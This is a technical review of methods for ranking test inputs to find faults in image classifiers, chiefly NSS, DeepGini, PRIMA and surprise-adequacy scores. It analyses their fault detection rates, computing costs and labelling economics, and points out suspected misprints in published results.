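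| Neurons kept | Average | MNIST, LeNet-1 | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.0 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| 5% | 52.9 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 53.9 |
| 10% | 54.1 | 53.3 | 57.4 | 54.1 |
| 20% | 55.8 | 56.7 | 61.2 | 54.9 |
| 100% | 56.6 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 55.1 |

Keeping all the neurons found more faults than keeping only the most sensitive 10% in all eight combinations, by 2.4 points on average. Leaving out the less sensitive neurons reduces computation but usually finds slightly fewer faults. There are exceptions when a different percentage is kept. For LeNet-1 on Fashion-MNIST, keeping 20% of the neurons did better than keeping all of them.

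Random selection averaged about 25% on the same pools, so even 1% of the neurons (about 41 of the 4,096 in ResNet-20) provided roughly four-fifths of the gain over random selection.

This may be because the sensitive neurons carry better information about faults than the others, or because most neurons move together, so that almost any small group would give a similar ranking. Scoring the pool with a random 1% or 10% of the neurons would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues report no such test. Sensitive neurons clearly did better than random ones in the training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but those experiments dealt with attacks, not with choosing inputs.

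Using one list of neurons for every input may also have a drawback. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks aimed at different classes moved much the same neurons in early layers but different ones in late layers, and NSS works in a late layer. If only a few images in the pool lie near the boundary between cats and dogs, a neuron that reacts mainly to those images will have a low total sensitivity and may be left off the list.

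### Neurons with large values

NSS adds up raw changes, so neurons with large activations contribute more to the score. Suppose one neuron usually ranges from 0 to 20 and another from 0 to 1. A change from 10 to 11 in the first adds 1 to the score, the same as a change from 0 to 1 in the second, even though the first change is minor and the second covers the neuron's whole usual range. Step 4 makes the imbalance worse, because neurons with large activations are also more likely to be on the list of sensitive neurons.

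Some inputs also have larger activations than others. In a ReLU network whose constants b are all zero, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation. It also doubles how far the activations move when the image is rotated or blurred, and so doubles the NSS score, although the network still predicts the same class. Real networks have nonzero constants and other steps that weaken this effect, but high-contrast images may still rank too high. The scaling step in DuFP, the method of Li and colleagues, removes this difference in activation size.

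Dividing each change by the neuron's original activation would put neurons with large and small activations on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared layers and called the result the sensitivity ratio. A change from 10 to 11 gives a ratio of 0.1. But the ratio can become very large for neurons that are almost inactive. For example, a change from 0.01 to 0.21 gives 20. In the VGG-16, the average ratio under a weak attack was 1.09 just before one of the late ReLU functions and 20.6 just after it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ReLU amplifies errors, but part of the increase may come from dividing by values that ReLU has brought close to zero.

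A safer correction would be to divide each neuron's change by the standard deviation of its activations over the pool. This resembles what MDSA does with the training data, and it would not single out neurons that are inactive for one input.

### Movement that does not lead towards an error

NSS measures how far the activations move but not in which direction. For example, a network might have two penultimate neurons, where the first neuron's activation is the cat score and the second's is the dog score. The network classifies three images as cats. The DeepGini scores are for the unaltered images.

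| Image | Activations, before → after | Gap between scores | NSS score | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 2) → (9, 4) | 5 → 5 | 4 | 0.01 |
| B | (4, 3) → (6, 3) | 1 → 3 | 2 | 0.39 |
| C | (3, 2.2) → (2.5, 2.7) | 0.8 → −0.2 | 1 | 0.43 |

Image A moves furthest, but its gap does not change. Image B moves away from the decision boundary. Only image C crosses the boundary, yet NSS ranks it last. DeepGini ranks the three images in the reverse order.

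In general, if vᵢ is neuron i's weight to the leading class minus its weight to the rival class, then

change in gap = Σ vᵢ · (change in neuron i)

Positive and negative terms can cancel here, whereas NSS adds absolute values. The change in the gap is therefore at most the total movement multiplied by the largest |vᵢ|, and it can be much smaller. The prediction must be stable under that transformation if all the penultimate neurons hardly move, but large movements don't necessarily make it unstable.

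In ResNet-20, a small shift of the input can add to the NSS score without changing the class scores. The standard version averages each of the 64 final feature maps over its 8 by 8 positions before it computes the class scores. Suppose a shift moves an activation of 3 from one position to the next. Two neurons change by 3 each, which adds 6 to the NSS score if both are on the list, but the map's average stays the same, and so do the class scores. Neighbouring positions in the final maps are 4 pixels apart in the input, and the largest shift in the experiments moves a CIFAR-10 image by 15% of its width, or nearly 5 pixels, so the experiments do include shifts of this size.

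*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) defines neuron sensitivity in a way that does depend on the boundary. This definition measures how much one neuron's output would have to change, with everything else held fixed, before the network changed its answer. The smaller the required change, the more sensitive the neuron. For image A, the required change is just over 5 for either neuron, and for C it is a little over 0.8. C is the most sensitive of the three images by this definition. But with two penultimate neurons like these, the measure depends only on the gap, so it would miss the same confident errors as DeepGini.

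For the same reason, it can sometimes be useful that NSS doesn't take the boundary into account. Image A could be a dog that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, and its large movement might be the only sign of the error. The experiments suggest that movement contains information about errors, though it measures instability imprecisely.

Liu and colleagues combine instability with closeness to the boundary. To measure instability, they take half the sum of the absolute differences between the final network's class probabilities and those of a saved version, then average this over the saved versions. This resembles the NSS formula, but because it uses probabilities, each comparison gives a value between 0 and 1, and no neuron with large activations can dominate. To measure closeness to the boundary, they subtract the margin between the two highest probabilities from 1. They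 standardise both measures over the pool to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then add them. A team could combine NSS with DeepGini in the same way, although Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### One random transformation per input

Each input's score also depends on which transformation is applied to it. If one image is rotated by 25 degrees and a similar one by 5 degrees, the first will probably move more neurons, whether or not the network misclassifies it.

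Some inputs barely change. The contrast factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the scaling factor from 0.8 to 1.2, and a factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged. If the program draws the factors evenly from these ranges, 10% of the contrast changes and 25% of the scalings use a factor within 0.05 of 1. With seven transformations, these inputs make up about 5% of the pool, and they will tend to rank near the bottom even if they are faults.

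This randomness affects an input's score more than it affects how NSS finds sensitive neurons, because the score depends on a single draw, while each neuron's total covers a tenth of the pool. Huang and colleagues averaged their results over five repetitions, which makes the reported FDR more reliable but leaves each ranking just as noisy.

Averaging each input's score over several transformations would reduce the noise. If half of the variance in scores reflects real differences between inputs and half comes from the random draw, the correlation between an input's score and its noise-free value is √0.5, or 0.71. With four independent draws per input, it rises to √(1/1.25), or 0.89. Each extra transformation requires another run of the network. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* already uses several transformations per image.

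Applying the same transformation to the whole pool would also remove this noise, without extra runs. But the result would then depend on which transformation the team chose, and the best choice differs between networks.

### Errors that stay put

Even a noise-free score would miss errors that are stable under mild transformations. If a network classifies a dog as a cat because the dog is lying on a sofa, rotating the image by ten degrees leaves the sofa in view, so the activations of the neurons that caused the error may hardly change.

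This weakens one of the arguments for NSS. Huang and colleagues suggest that it can find confident errors caused by attacks or by backdoors, which are hidden patterns that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. Their fault detection experiments used neither, and they excluded adversarial images because such images may not represent the inputs a network receives in use. Errors caused by backdoors could also be hard for NSS to find, because an attacker would want the network to respond to the pattern reliably. If a slight blur does not stop that response, it may not move the relevant neurons much either.

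### PRIMA watches the output

PRIMA, the learned ranking method that Wang, You and colleagues introduced in 2021, also measures instability, but in the predictions instead of the hidden neurons. It alters both the input and the network, for example by disturbing some of the weights or blocking some of the neurons. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, it used 100 altered networks and changed 10% of the neurons or weights.

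PRIMA then records how often the predicted class changes and how far the class probabilities move. A ranking model, trained on inputs with known labels, combines these measurements into one score. NSS has no such training step and uses a fixed sum.

For the three cat images in the example, altering the input would change the predicted class only for C. A's gap, and therefore its probabilities, would stay the same, so PRIMA would not treat the movement of A's neurons as instability. But if A is a confident error whose only warning sign is in the hidden layer, this test could miss it. PRIMA might still detect the error by altering the network. If A's large gap depends on a few neurons, blocking them may change the prediction, much as FAST lowers the confidence of some errors by removing neurons.

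NSS and PRIMA also differ in what they alter and in whether they learn from labels, so comparing them does not show whether it is better to measure movement in the hidden layer or in the output. Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping NSS the same but measuring movement in the network's final layer. In seven of the eight combinations, NSS found fewer faults this way than when it measured movement in the last encoder layer.

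## What the computation costs

Most methods that read the hidden layers take longer to run than DeepGini, and the difference can be anything from a few seconds to several days. Most of it depends on how many forward passes a method needs (a forward pass runs the network once on one input) and on four other quantities:

- N, the number of inputs in the pool
- T, the number of training inputs
- d, the number of neurons the method reads for each input
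- C, the number of classes

The last column of the table counts basic operations, such as comparisons and multiplications, and ignores constant factors.

| Method | Passes over the pool | Passes over the training data | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | N | 0 | N·C |
| NAC with CTM | N | 0 | N·d |
| KMNC with CTM | N | T | N·d |
| NAC with CAM | N | 0 | up to N²·d |
| KMNC with CAM | N | T | up to N²·d |
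| LSA, DSA | N | T | N·T·d |
| MDSA | N | T | (N + T)·d² |
| NSS, all neurons | 2N | 0 | N·d |
| NSS, 10% of neurons | 2.2N | 0 | 0.2·N·d |

A team can reuse the results of the passes over the training data for every later pool, but must repeat the passes whenever it retrains the network. LSA also has to fit its density estimate, and Weiss and Tonella warn that the fitting time can grow with the square or even the cube of T.

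The surprise scores in the MNIST experiment used 1,600 neurons and 60,000 training images. For a pool of 10,000 images, DeepGini needs about 100,000 operations after the forward passes, MDSA about 180 billion and DSA 960 billion. DeepGini took about 1 second, per-class MDSA 60 seconds and DSA 1,060 seconds. MDSA was faster relative to DSA than the operation counts suggest, probably because processors multiply large matrices very efficiently.

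### Measured times

Li and colleagues timed 23 existing methods and their own, DuFP, on a server with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The table shows some of their timings. The pools contain 10,000 images for Fashion-MNIST, 26,032 for SVHN and 5,000 for ImageNet-100, and 70,000 texts for DBPedia. DeiT is a transformer for images.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | SVHN, VGG-16 | ImageNet-100, DeiT | DBPedia, BERT |
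|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.03 s | 0.06 s | 0.02 s | 0.06 s |
| NSS | 4.9 s | 12.4 s | 1 min 54 s | not run |
| NAC, CAM | 7.0 s | 13 min 39 s | 22 s | 1 min 30 s |
| FAST | 7.1 s | 15 min 24 s | 46 min 55 s | 1 h 32 min |
| NAC, CTM | 8.2 s | 1 min 3 s | 24 s | 1 min 21 s |
| DuFP | 12.8 s | 35 s | 4 min 54 s | 19 min 5 s |
| Per-class LSA | 17 s | 3 min 47 s | 5 min 42 s | 1 h 3 min |
| Per-class MDSA | 32 s | 25 min 49 s | 5 min 27 s | 13 min 16 s |
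| LSA | 60 s | 26 min 27 s | 6 min 55 s | over 10 h |
| KMNC, CTM | 11 min 47 s | 3 h 49 min | 5 min 55 s | 1 h 25 min |
| Per-class DSA | 23 min 23 s | 9 h 52 min | 7 min 40 s | over 10 h |
| PRIMA | 31 min 54 s | 1 h 11 min | not run | not run |
| KMNC, CAM | 2 h 18 min | over 100 h | over 10 h | over 10 h |

PRIMA is slow because it runs many altered networks on every input. FAST reruns a sample of training inputs for every neuron in a layer, so its running time rises steeply with the size of the network and the layer.

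### Greedy coverage

CAM is slow with KMNC because it recounts the new coverage of every remaining input after each choice. The N² in the cost model is a worst case that applies only while new inputs keep adding coverage. In the MNIST experiment by Feng and colleagues, with 10,000 images and 258 neurons, the 22 choices for NAC at a threshold of 0.75 take about 57 million comparisons, and the 8,814 choices for KMNC take about 13 billion. A program that checks each of KMNC's 1,000 sections separately would need 1,000 times as many comparisons for KMNC.

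This explains why CAM takes no longer than CTM for NAC on Fashion-MNIST but about 12 times as long for KMNC. Weiss and Tonella could not finish KMNC with 1,000 sections in a reasonable time across their many networks, so they used two sections. Ranking surprise values greedily added less than a second in their study because there are only 1,000 buckets to fill.

The cost model also predicts CAM's time of over 100 hours on SVHN. KMNC with CTM, whose time should grow with N·d, took 19.4 times as long on SVHN as on Fashion-MNIST. CAM should add another factor of N, which is 2.6 times as large for SVHN. Multiplying CAM's 2 hours 18 minutes on Fashion-MNIST by 19.4 and 2.6 gives about 116 hours.

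### Comparing with the training data

Per-class DSA took 25 times as long on SVHN as on Fashion-MNIST. The product N·T is only 3.2 times as large, so VGG-16 must account for a further factor of about 8. For KMNC with CTM, the corresponding factor is 7.5. Both are close to the expected factor if each feature map counts as one neuron, because VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps in its convolutional layers, about 6.1 times as many as ResNet-20's 688.

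DSA was slower than the other surprise scores partly because Li and colleagues computed it from all the intermediate activations, while methods such as per-class MLSA used a single layer. DSA would also be faster if it used only a sample of the training data, since its running time is proportional to T.

With ten classes, a per-class version of LSA compares each input with about a tenth of the training data, which reduced the time on Fashion-MNIST from 60 to 17 seconds. If this made the comparisons ten times faster and changed nothing else, they took about 47 of the original 60 seconds, and other work, mostly forward passes over the training images, took 13. DuFP reads only the penultimate layer and took 12.8 seconds, so it probably spent most of its time on the same forward passes. If so, a second pool for the same network would take much less time.

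The time MDSA takes to score an input does not depend on T, because the program needs only the mean and the covariance matrix. Its speed advantage over LSA should therefore grow with the training set. Per-class MDSA was slower than per-class LSA on Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training images) but almost five times as fast on DBPedia (560,000 training texts).

MDSA's matrix has d² entries for d neurons, so the method becomes impractical when d is large. With 1,600 neurons and four bytes per number, the matrix takes up 10 MB. With the 94,059 neurons that Jin and colleagues count in ResNet-50, it would take up 35 GB, and a per-class version of MDSA would need one such matrix for every class.

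DSA can also run out of memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate the worst case for a program that processes 32 images at a time in each of 8 threads and holds every difference between the new and the training activations:

8 × 32 × 60,000 × 1,600 × 4 bytes = 98.3 GB

The training activations need only 0.38 GB. A program can avoid storing the differences by computing the squared distance between x and y as |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. It then stores one number per pair of images, or about 61 MB for the same batches.

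### What NSS saves by keeping 10% of the neurons

NSS needs at least two forward passes per input, one for the original and one for the altered version. Keeping fewer neurons does not reduce this number, because the network still computes all its activations in each pass. Finding the sensitive neurons adds two passes for each input in the 10% sample, which brings the total to 2.2N passes for N inputs.

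The program reads 0.2·N·d activations instead of N·d, because it reads all d neurons for a tenth of the pool and then a tenth of the neurons for the whole pool. It also needs less storage if it keeps the activations. For ResNet-20, storing 4,096 activations for both versions of 10,000 images takes 328 MB, and storing 10% of them takes 33 MB. A program can avoid storing them at all by adding up the changes as it goes and discarding the activations.

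Huang and colleagues break down the running time, measured on a server with four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. These figures are for LeNet-1 on MNIST, with the time per image calculated for a pool of 10,000.

| Step | Images | Neurons read | Time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sensitive neurons | 1,000 | all | 36.8 s | 36.8 ms |
| Score the pool | 10,000 | 10% | 5.6 s | 0.56 ms |
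| Score the pool without finding sensitive neurons | 10,000 | all | 382.7 s | 38.3 ms |

Keeping 10% of the neurons reduced the total time from 382.7 to 42.4 seconds. None of this saving came from inference. Scoring an image with 10% of the neurons takes 0.56 ms, including both forward passes, so the passes take at most 1.5% of the 38.3 ms needed with all the neurons.

The number of neurons cannot explain the whole speedup either. Reading a tenth of the neurons should take about a tenth of the time, or 3.8 ms per image, but it took 0.56 ms. The full run took only 8% longer for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (415.3 seconds) than for LeNet-1, even though VGG-16 has more than 70 times as many activations. Most of the time in the full run was therefore probably a fixed overhead per image. For example, the program may have handled images one by one when it read all the neurons and in batches when it read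 a few.

The timings by Li and colleagues support this explanation. Their complete NSS run took 4.9 seconds for ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, while Huang and colleagues needed 73.1 seconds for the two steps with the same type of network and number of images. The newer graphics card may account for part of the difference, but a factor of 15 suggests that the program was different too.

The larger image pool explains the longer NSS times on SVHN better than sorting, the cause Huang and colleagues give. The SVHN pool has 2.6 times as many images as MNIST's, and scoring with LeNet-5 took 2.2 times as long. A computer sorts 26,032 numbers in a few milliseconds.

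### Parameters counted as neurons

Huang and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to score inputs with all the neurons because, they say, VGG-16 has 35,749,834 of them. This number is far too high to be a count of neuron activations. Their figure of 44,426 for LeNet-5 is a count of parameters, as this breakdown shows.

| Layer of LeNet-5, 28-by-28 grey image | Activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
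| First convolution | 6 × 24 × 24 = 3,456 | 6 × (25 + 1) = 156 |
| First pooling | 6 × 12 × 12 = 864 | 0 |
| Second convolution | 16 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 | 16 × (150 + 1) = 2,416 |
| Second pooling | 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 | 0 |
| First fully connected | 120 | 120 × (256 + 1) = 30,840 |
| Second fully connected | 84 | 84 × (120 + 1) = 10,164 |
| Output | 10 | 10 × (84 + 1) = 850 |
| Total | 5,814 | 44,426 |

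The figure for LeNet-1 fits less well. Huang and colleagues list 3,350 neurons, while the usual version has 3,246 parameters and 3,850 activations.

The distinction matters much more for VGG-16, whose convolutional layers produce about 276,000 activations on a 32-by-32 image, roughly 1/130 of the listed number. These activations take up 1.1 MB per image, and a graphics card can subtract and add up that many numbers in far less than a millisecond, so there is little reason to leave out neurons just to save time.

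### How long DeepGini takes

Li and colleagues report that DeepGini took 0.03 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, while Liu and colleagues report between 5 and 19 seconds for output-based scores. The 0.03 seconds almost certainly excludes the forward passes. DeepGini took only 0.02 seconds for 5,000 photographs with DeiT, which is much larger than the ResNet-20 used for Fashion-MNIST and would have taken far longer if the forward passes were included.

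Liu and colleagues seem to include inference in their times, which rise from about 5 seconds for LeNet-5 to 19 seconds for a 152-layer ResNet, although both pools contain 10,000 images and the formula itself takes only milliseconds. Their own method runs 30 saved versions of the network on each input, so we can use it to estimate the inference time. If both methods have the same fixed overhead, dividing their method's extra time by 29 gives the time for one version.

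| Network | Output-based score | 30 versions | Inference for one version | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.9 s | 33.6 s | 0.9 s | 6.0 s |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 s | 64.9 s | 2.0 s | 6.4 s |
| DenseNet-201 | 16.5 s | 311.1 s | 10.2 s | 6.3 s |
| ResNet-152 | 19.0 s | 374.2 s | 12.2 s | 6.7 s |

The remaining time is about 6 seconds for all four networks, which suggests that the estimate is sound. It may be spent loading the network and the images, and it makes up nearly all of LeNet's total time. Large networks take longer because of inference.

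Running times in other measurements also depend on the network. Wizwand's page of collected benchmark results *Fault-revealing probability estimation on Cifar-10 (test)* (2026) lists 3.5 seconds for DeepGini with ResNet-18, and its *Fault-revealing probability estimation on Cifar-100 (test)* (2026) lists 29 seconds with ResNet-152. Weiss and Tonella measured 1 to 3 seconds with small networks and say that on MNIST this is essentially the time for the forward passes. In the same experiment, Monte Carlo dropout ran the network 200 times per image and took 221 seconds.

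How much longer NSS takes than DeepGini depends on whether the team has already run the network on the pool. If both methods start from scratch, NSS takes a little over twice as long, plus the time to alter the images and read the neurons. This is far less than the factor of about 160 between the figures of 0.03 and 4.9 seconds. NSS makes 22,000 forward passes in those 4.9 seconds, so the 10,000 passes that DeepGini needs would take at most 2.2 seconds. If the team has stored the class probabilities, DeepGini needs no further passes, while NSS still has to run at least the altered images.

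### Computing time against labelling time

Most of these differences matter little once people have to label the selected inputs. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of a label, c, with the value of finding a fault, v. Another label is worthwhile if its chance of revealing a fault is above c/v. In the paper's example, a label costs $1 and a fault is worth $20, so the team should stop labeling when fewer than 5% of labels reveal faults.

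The same comparison works for computing time. A slower method is worthwhile if

v × (extra faults found) > (price per hour) × (extra hours of computing)

Suppose the team rents a server for $2 an hour and uses the prices from *AdaStop*. With the times that Li and colleagues measured, ranking a pool costs:

| Method and pool | Time | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| NSS, Fashion-MNIST | 4.9 s | $0.003 |
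| LSA, Fashion-MNIST | 60 s | $0.03 |
| Per-class DSA, Fashion-MNIST | 23 min | $0.78 |
| KMNC with CAM, Fashion-MNIST | 2 h 18 min | $4.60 |
| KMNC with CAM, SVHN | over 100 h | over $200 |

Buying 1,000 labels costs the team $1,000. Raising the FDR by one percentage point reveals ten more faults, worth $200, which would pay for 100 hours of computing. Even per-class DSA costs less than one label. At these prices, the choice between DeepGini, NSS and the surprise scores depends only on how many faults they find per label.

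When NSS kept all the neurons instead of 10% for LeNet-1 on MNIST, Huang and colleagues' program took 340 seconds longer, which costs 19 cents. With 2,000 labels, keeping all the neurons revealed 120 more faults, raising the FDR by six percentage points.

*CAFD* (2026) describes a method that combines output-based scores with distances to the training data and with concepts that a vision-language model recognises in the images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wizwand lists 8.4 seconds for this method, 4.9 more than for DeepGini. In the first 100 images, it found 75 distinct faults and DeepGini found 61, counting misclassified images with the same apparent cause as one fault. The extra time probably does not include training the method, but finding 14 more distinct faults would justify many hours of training too.

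The choice of when to stop labelling can also affect net value much more than computing time does. Shen and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images with DeepGini and stopped when fewer than 5% of the last 20 labels revealed faults. By then, 2,348 labels had revealed 945 of the 1,196 faults, for a net value of $16,552. Labelling all 10,000 images would have given $13,920. Stopping after 50 correct predictions in a row gave $18,272, which is $1,720 more than the first rule gave and equal to the price of 860 hours of computing.

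The first rule probably stops too early because 20 labels are too few to estimate the share of faults. The measured share can only be a multiple of 5%, so it falls below 5% only when the last 20 labels contain no faults. Even if 10% of the inputs are still faults, a set of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none. The 5% steps also explain why thresholds of 1% and 5% led to the same stopping point, which Shen and colleagues attribute to sharp drops in the fault rate.

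Waiting time also matters little in most cases. If a person needs 30 seconds to label an image, 1,000 images take more than eight hours. Per-class DSA would delay the start of labelling by 23 minutes, and labellers could work on the images that DeepGini ranks first while it runs.

Even for a large network, the extra computation for NSS costs little compared with labeling. For a pool of 10,000 inputs, NSS needs 12,000 more forward passes than DeepGini. At one second per pass, these would take 3.3 hours and cost $6.67, less than the cost of seven labels.

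Computing costs start to matter when the pool is very large, such as the inputs a widely used product records. At the speeds measured on Fashion-MNIST, ranking 100 million images would take NSS 13.5 hours and cost $27. Per-class DSA would take 162 days on one server and cost about $7,800, far more than the 1,000 labels would cost. But the team could first draw a million images at random and rank only those, which would take DSA 39 hours and cost $78. If 5% of the images are faults, this smaller pool still contains 50,000 faults, and 1,000 labels can reveal at most 1,000 of them.

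Milliseconds matter when a device must decide immediately which inputs to keep. A car camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. Per-class DSA took 140 ms per image on Fashion-MNIST, so it could not keep up with the camera. NSS took about 0.5 ms per image, but that was for small images on a server with a fast graphics card, and a car's computer would be slower.

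## Fault detection across network architectures

By 2022, the evidence suggested that scores based on a network's output found more faults than scores based on its hidden layers, whatever the type of network. That year, Weiss and Tonella repeated the DeepGini experiments, comparing DeepGini with 38 other methods: 24 coverage rankings, 10 surprise rankings and 4 other measures of uncertainty. They trained 100 copies of each network because randomness in training can change how well a method performs. DeepGini did better than the coverage and surprise rankings on three image datasets and on film reviews classified by a transformer.

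Ranking by the highest class probability alone (called "softmax" below) worked about as well as DeepGini, with APFD scores within 0.3 points in all eight pools. Monte Carlo dropout was less consistent. It beat DeepGini by 90.6 to 87.8 on MNIST with corrupted images added, but scored 60.4 to DeepGini's 73.5 on the ordinary film reviews.

NAC with CTM scored 26.5 on those film reviews, so the reviews that activated the most neurons were mostly ones the transformer classified correctly. BERT showed the same pattern on DBPedia, but DeiT, the image transformer, showed the opposite. A team therefore can't choose the sort order just from knowing that a network is a transformer.

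### The 2024 results for NSS

Huang and colleagues then reported that NSS, a method based on hidden layers, could beat the output-based scores on most networks. NSS ranks inputs by how much a mild transformation changes the activations of the most sensitive neurons. They compared it with ten other methods and random selection on LeNet-1, LeNet-5, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which by their count have 5, 7, 20 and 21 layers.

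The experiments used deliberately under-trained networks so that the pools would contain enough faults. The LeNet-1 network classified 89.5% of the MNIST test images correctly, while the MNIST networks of Weiss and Tonella averaged 99.2%. Every test image was also altered with one of seven mild transformations, which raised the average share of faults from 13.6% to 25.3%.

The table gives the FDR in percent when each method selected 5% of the pool.

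| Dataset, network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Random | NSS | DeepGini | Softmax | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 89.5 | 21.3 | 81.8 | 61.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 91.8 | 18.8 | 81.8 | 58.2 | 55.7 | 54.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 79.0 | 31.2 | 70.2 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 50.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 86.1 | 26.3 | 89.4 | 55.0 | 70.3 | 54.8 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 84.2 | 28.8 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
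| SVHN, VGG-16 | 92.0 | 16.0 | 77.3 | 53.0 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 82.5 | 30.9 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 86.1 | 28.8 | 71.4 | 50.4 | 60.8 | 48.3 |

For LeNet-1 on MNIST, 500 labels would reveal 409 faults with NSS, 309 with DeepGini and about 107 with random selection. NSS had the highest fault detection rate (FDR) in 28 of the 32 combinations of network and budget, and the four exceptions were all on SVHN. With LeNet-5, PRIMA had the highest FDR at budgets of 5% and 10%, and softmax, DeepGini and Monte Carlo dropout were also slightly ahead of NSS at 5%. With VGG-16, softmax had the highest FDR at 15% (58.2%, against 54.3% for NSS) and at 20% (52.1% against 43.3%).

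The two softmax wins may be misprints. Softmax had an FDR of 54.6% at a budget of 10%, so to reach 58.2% at 15% it must have found faults in 65% of the additional images. That is a higher rate than in the first 5% of the pool, where it should do best. If both winning FDRs were ten points lower, softmax's FDR would fall smoothly from 59.7% to 42.1% as the budget grew, and NSS would win at all four budgets.

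DeepGini and softmax normally give almost the same ranking, but here their FDRs for ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST differ by 15 points, so one of the two measurements is probably wrong. NSS still leads softmax by an average of 14 points at a 5% budget, but the size of its advantage over DeepGini is doubtful.

### Variety of faults and gains from retraining

Huang and colleagues also counted fault types, where a type is a pair of correct class and predicted class. A dog labeled "cat" and a cat labeled "dog" are therefore different types, and ten classes allow 10 × 9 = 90 types. They plotted the number of types found as the budget grew to 20% of the pool and computed the RAUC of that curve.

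NSS scored highest on all eight networks, averaging 86.0, compared with 79.5 for DeepGini and 74.1 for random selection. However, its curve stayed above the others only when the budget exceeded about 13% of the pool, so a team with a small budget may not find more fault types with NSS than with another method.

Many of the faults NSS found were of the same types. For ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, it found more than twice as many faults as random selection at a 20% budget, but its variety score was only slightly higher, at 72.1 compared with 71.6. DeepGini scored 62.3, lower than random selection.

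To test whether the selected images help repair a network, Huang and colleagues added them to the training data and trained for another 40 passes. When they added 5% of the pool, accuracy rose by an average of 6.2 points with NSS, 4.8 with DeepGini and 4.4 with random selection. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the selection method, as one would expect from under-trained networks, which improve with almost any further training.

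DeepGini reportedly gave the largest gains for LeNet-5 on MNIST at every budget. However, its reported gain of 8.62 points at a 20% budget would raise the original accuracy of 91.79% to an impossible 100.41%, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The NSS gain of 7.47 points gives a plausible 99.26%.

### The best settings depend on the network

NSS normally reads the last encoder layer, but Huang and colleagues tried other layers too. The table gives the FDR at a 20% budget.

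| Dataset, network | Random | First encoder layer | Second to last | Last | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 21.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 56.7 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 31.3 | 57.2 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 28.9 | 47.7 | 51.8 | 56.3 | 50.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 26.2 | 44.3 | 60.7 | 63.9 | 49.4 |
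| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 40.0 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 30.8 | 40.5 | 52.4 | 60.0 | 45.7 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 53.8 |

In the LeNets, moving from the first encoder layer to the last adds 2 to 9 points. In ResNet-20 and VGG-16 it adds 20 to 25, and for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 the first layer is hardly better than random selection. Huang and colleagues explain that early layers respond to local details while deep layers respond to the image as a whole. A slight shift moves every edge in a picture, so it changes early activations whether or not the network recognises the object. LeNet has so few layers that its first encoder layer is close to its last.

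Reading the output layer works best only for VGG-16 on SVHN. This is also the network on which softmax reportedly beat NSS, so the output may be more informative there.

The layer seems to differ between experiments, which matters for reproducing these results. All four LeNet figures in the "second to last" column match the FDRs that Huang and colleagues report elsewhere for keeping 20% of the neurons in the last encoder layer. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the figures in the "last" column match instead. Huang and colleagues therefore probably kept 20% of the neurons in this test and used the second-to-last layer for the main LeNet results.

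The choice of transformation matters even more. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by scoring the whole pool with a single transformation. Each cell shows the FDR at 5% and 20% budgets.

| Transformation | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 81.4 / 77.0 | 66.8 / 49.4 |
| Brightness | 65.2 / 48.6 | 62.5 / 48.7 |
| Scaling | 64.4 / 50.2 | 74.2 / 56.6 |
| Shift | 52.0 / 41.6 | 79.0 / 65.2 |
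| Shear | 51.2 / 43.4 | 69.4 / 58.6 |
| Contrast | 48.4 / 35.2 | 63.0 / 48.5 |
| Rotation | 44.8 / 37.2 | 65.2 / 54.6 |
| Random choice for each image | 71.4 / 54.1 | 68.6 / 60.7 |
| DeepGini, for comparison | 50.4 / 35.4 | 60.2 / 48.5 |

Blur works best for ResNet-20 and shift for VGG-16. With 2,000 labels, NSS with blur would find 1,540 faults in the ResNet-20 pool, compared with 1,082 for the usual random mixture and 708 for DeepGini. With rotation or contrast, NSS would find fewer faults than DeepGini at the 5% budget.

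The random mixture loses accuracy quickly for ResNet-20, from 71.4% to 54.1%, while blur alone hardly declines, possibly because blur changes this network's neuron activations more than the other transformations do. Blurred images, about a seventh of the pool, would then make up most of the top of a mixed ranking. A budget of 20% would use up most of them, and the remaining selections would come mainly from images with weaker transformations.

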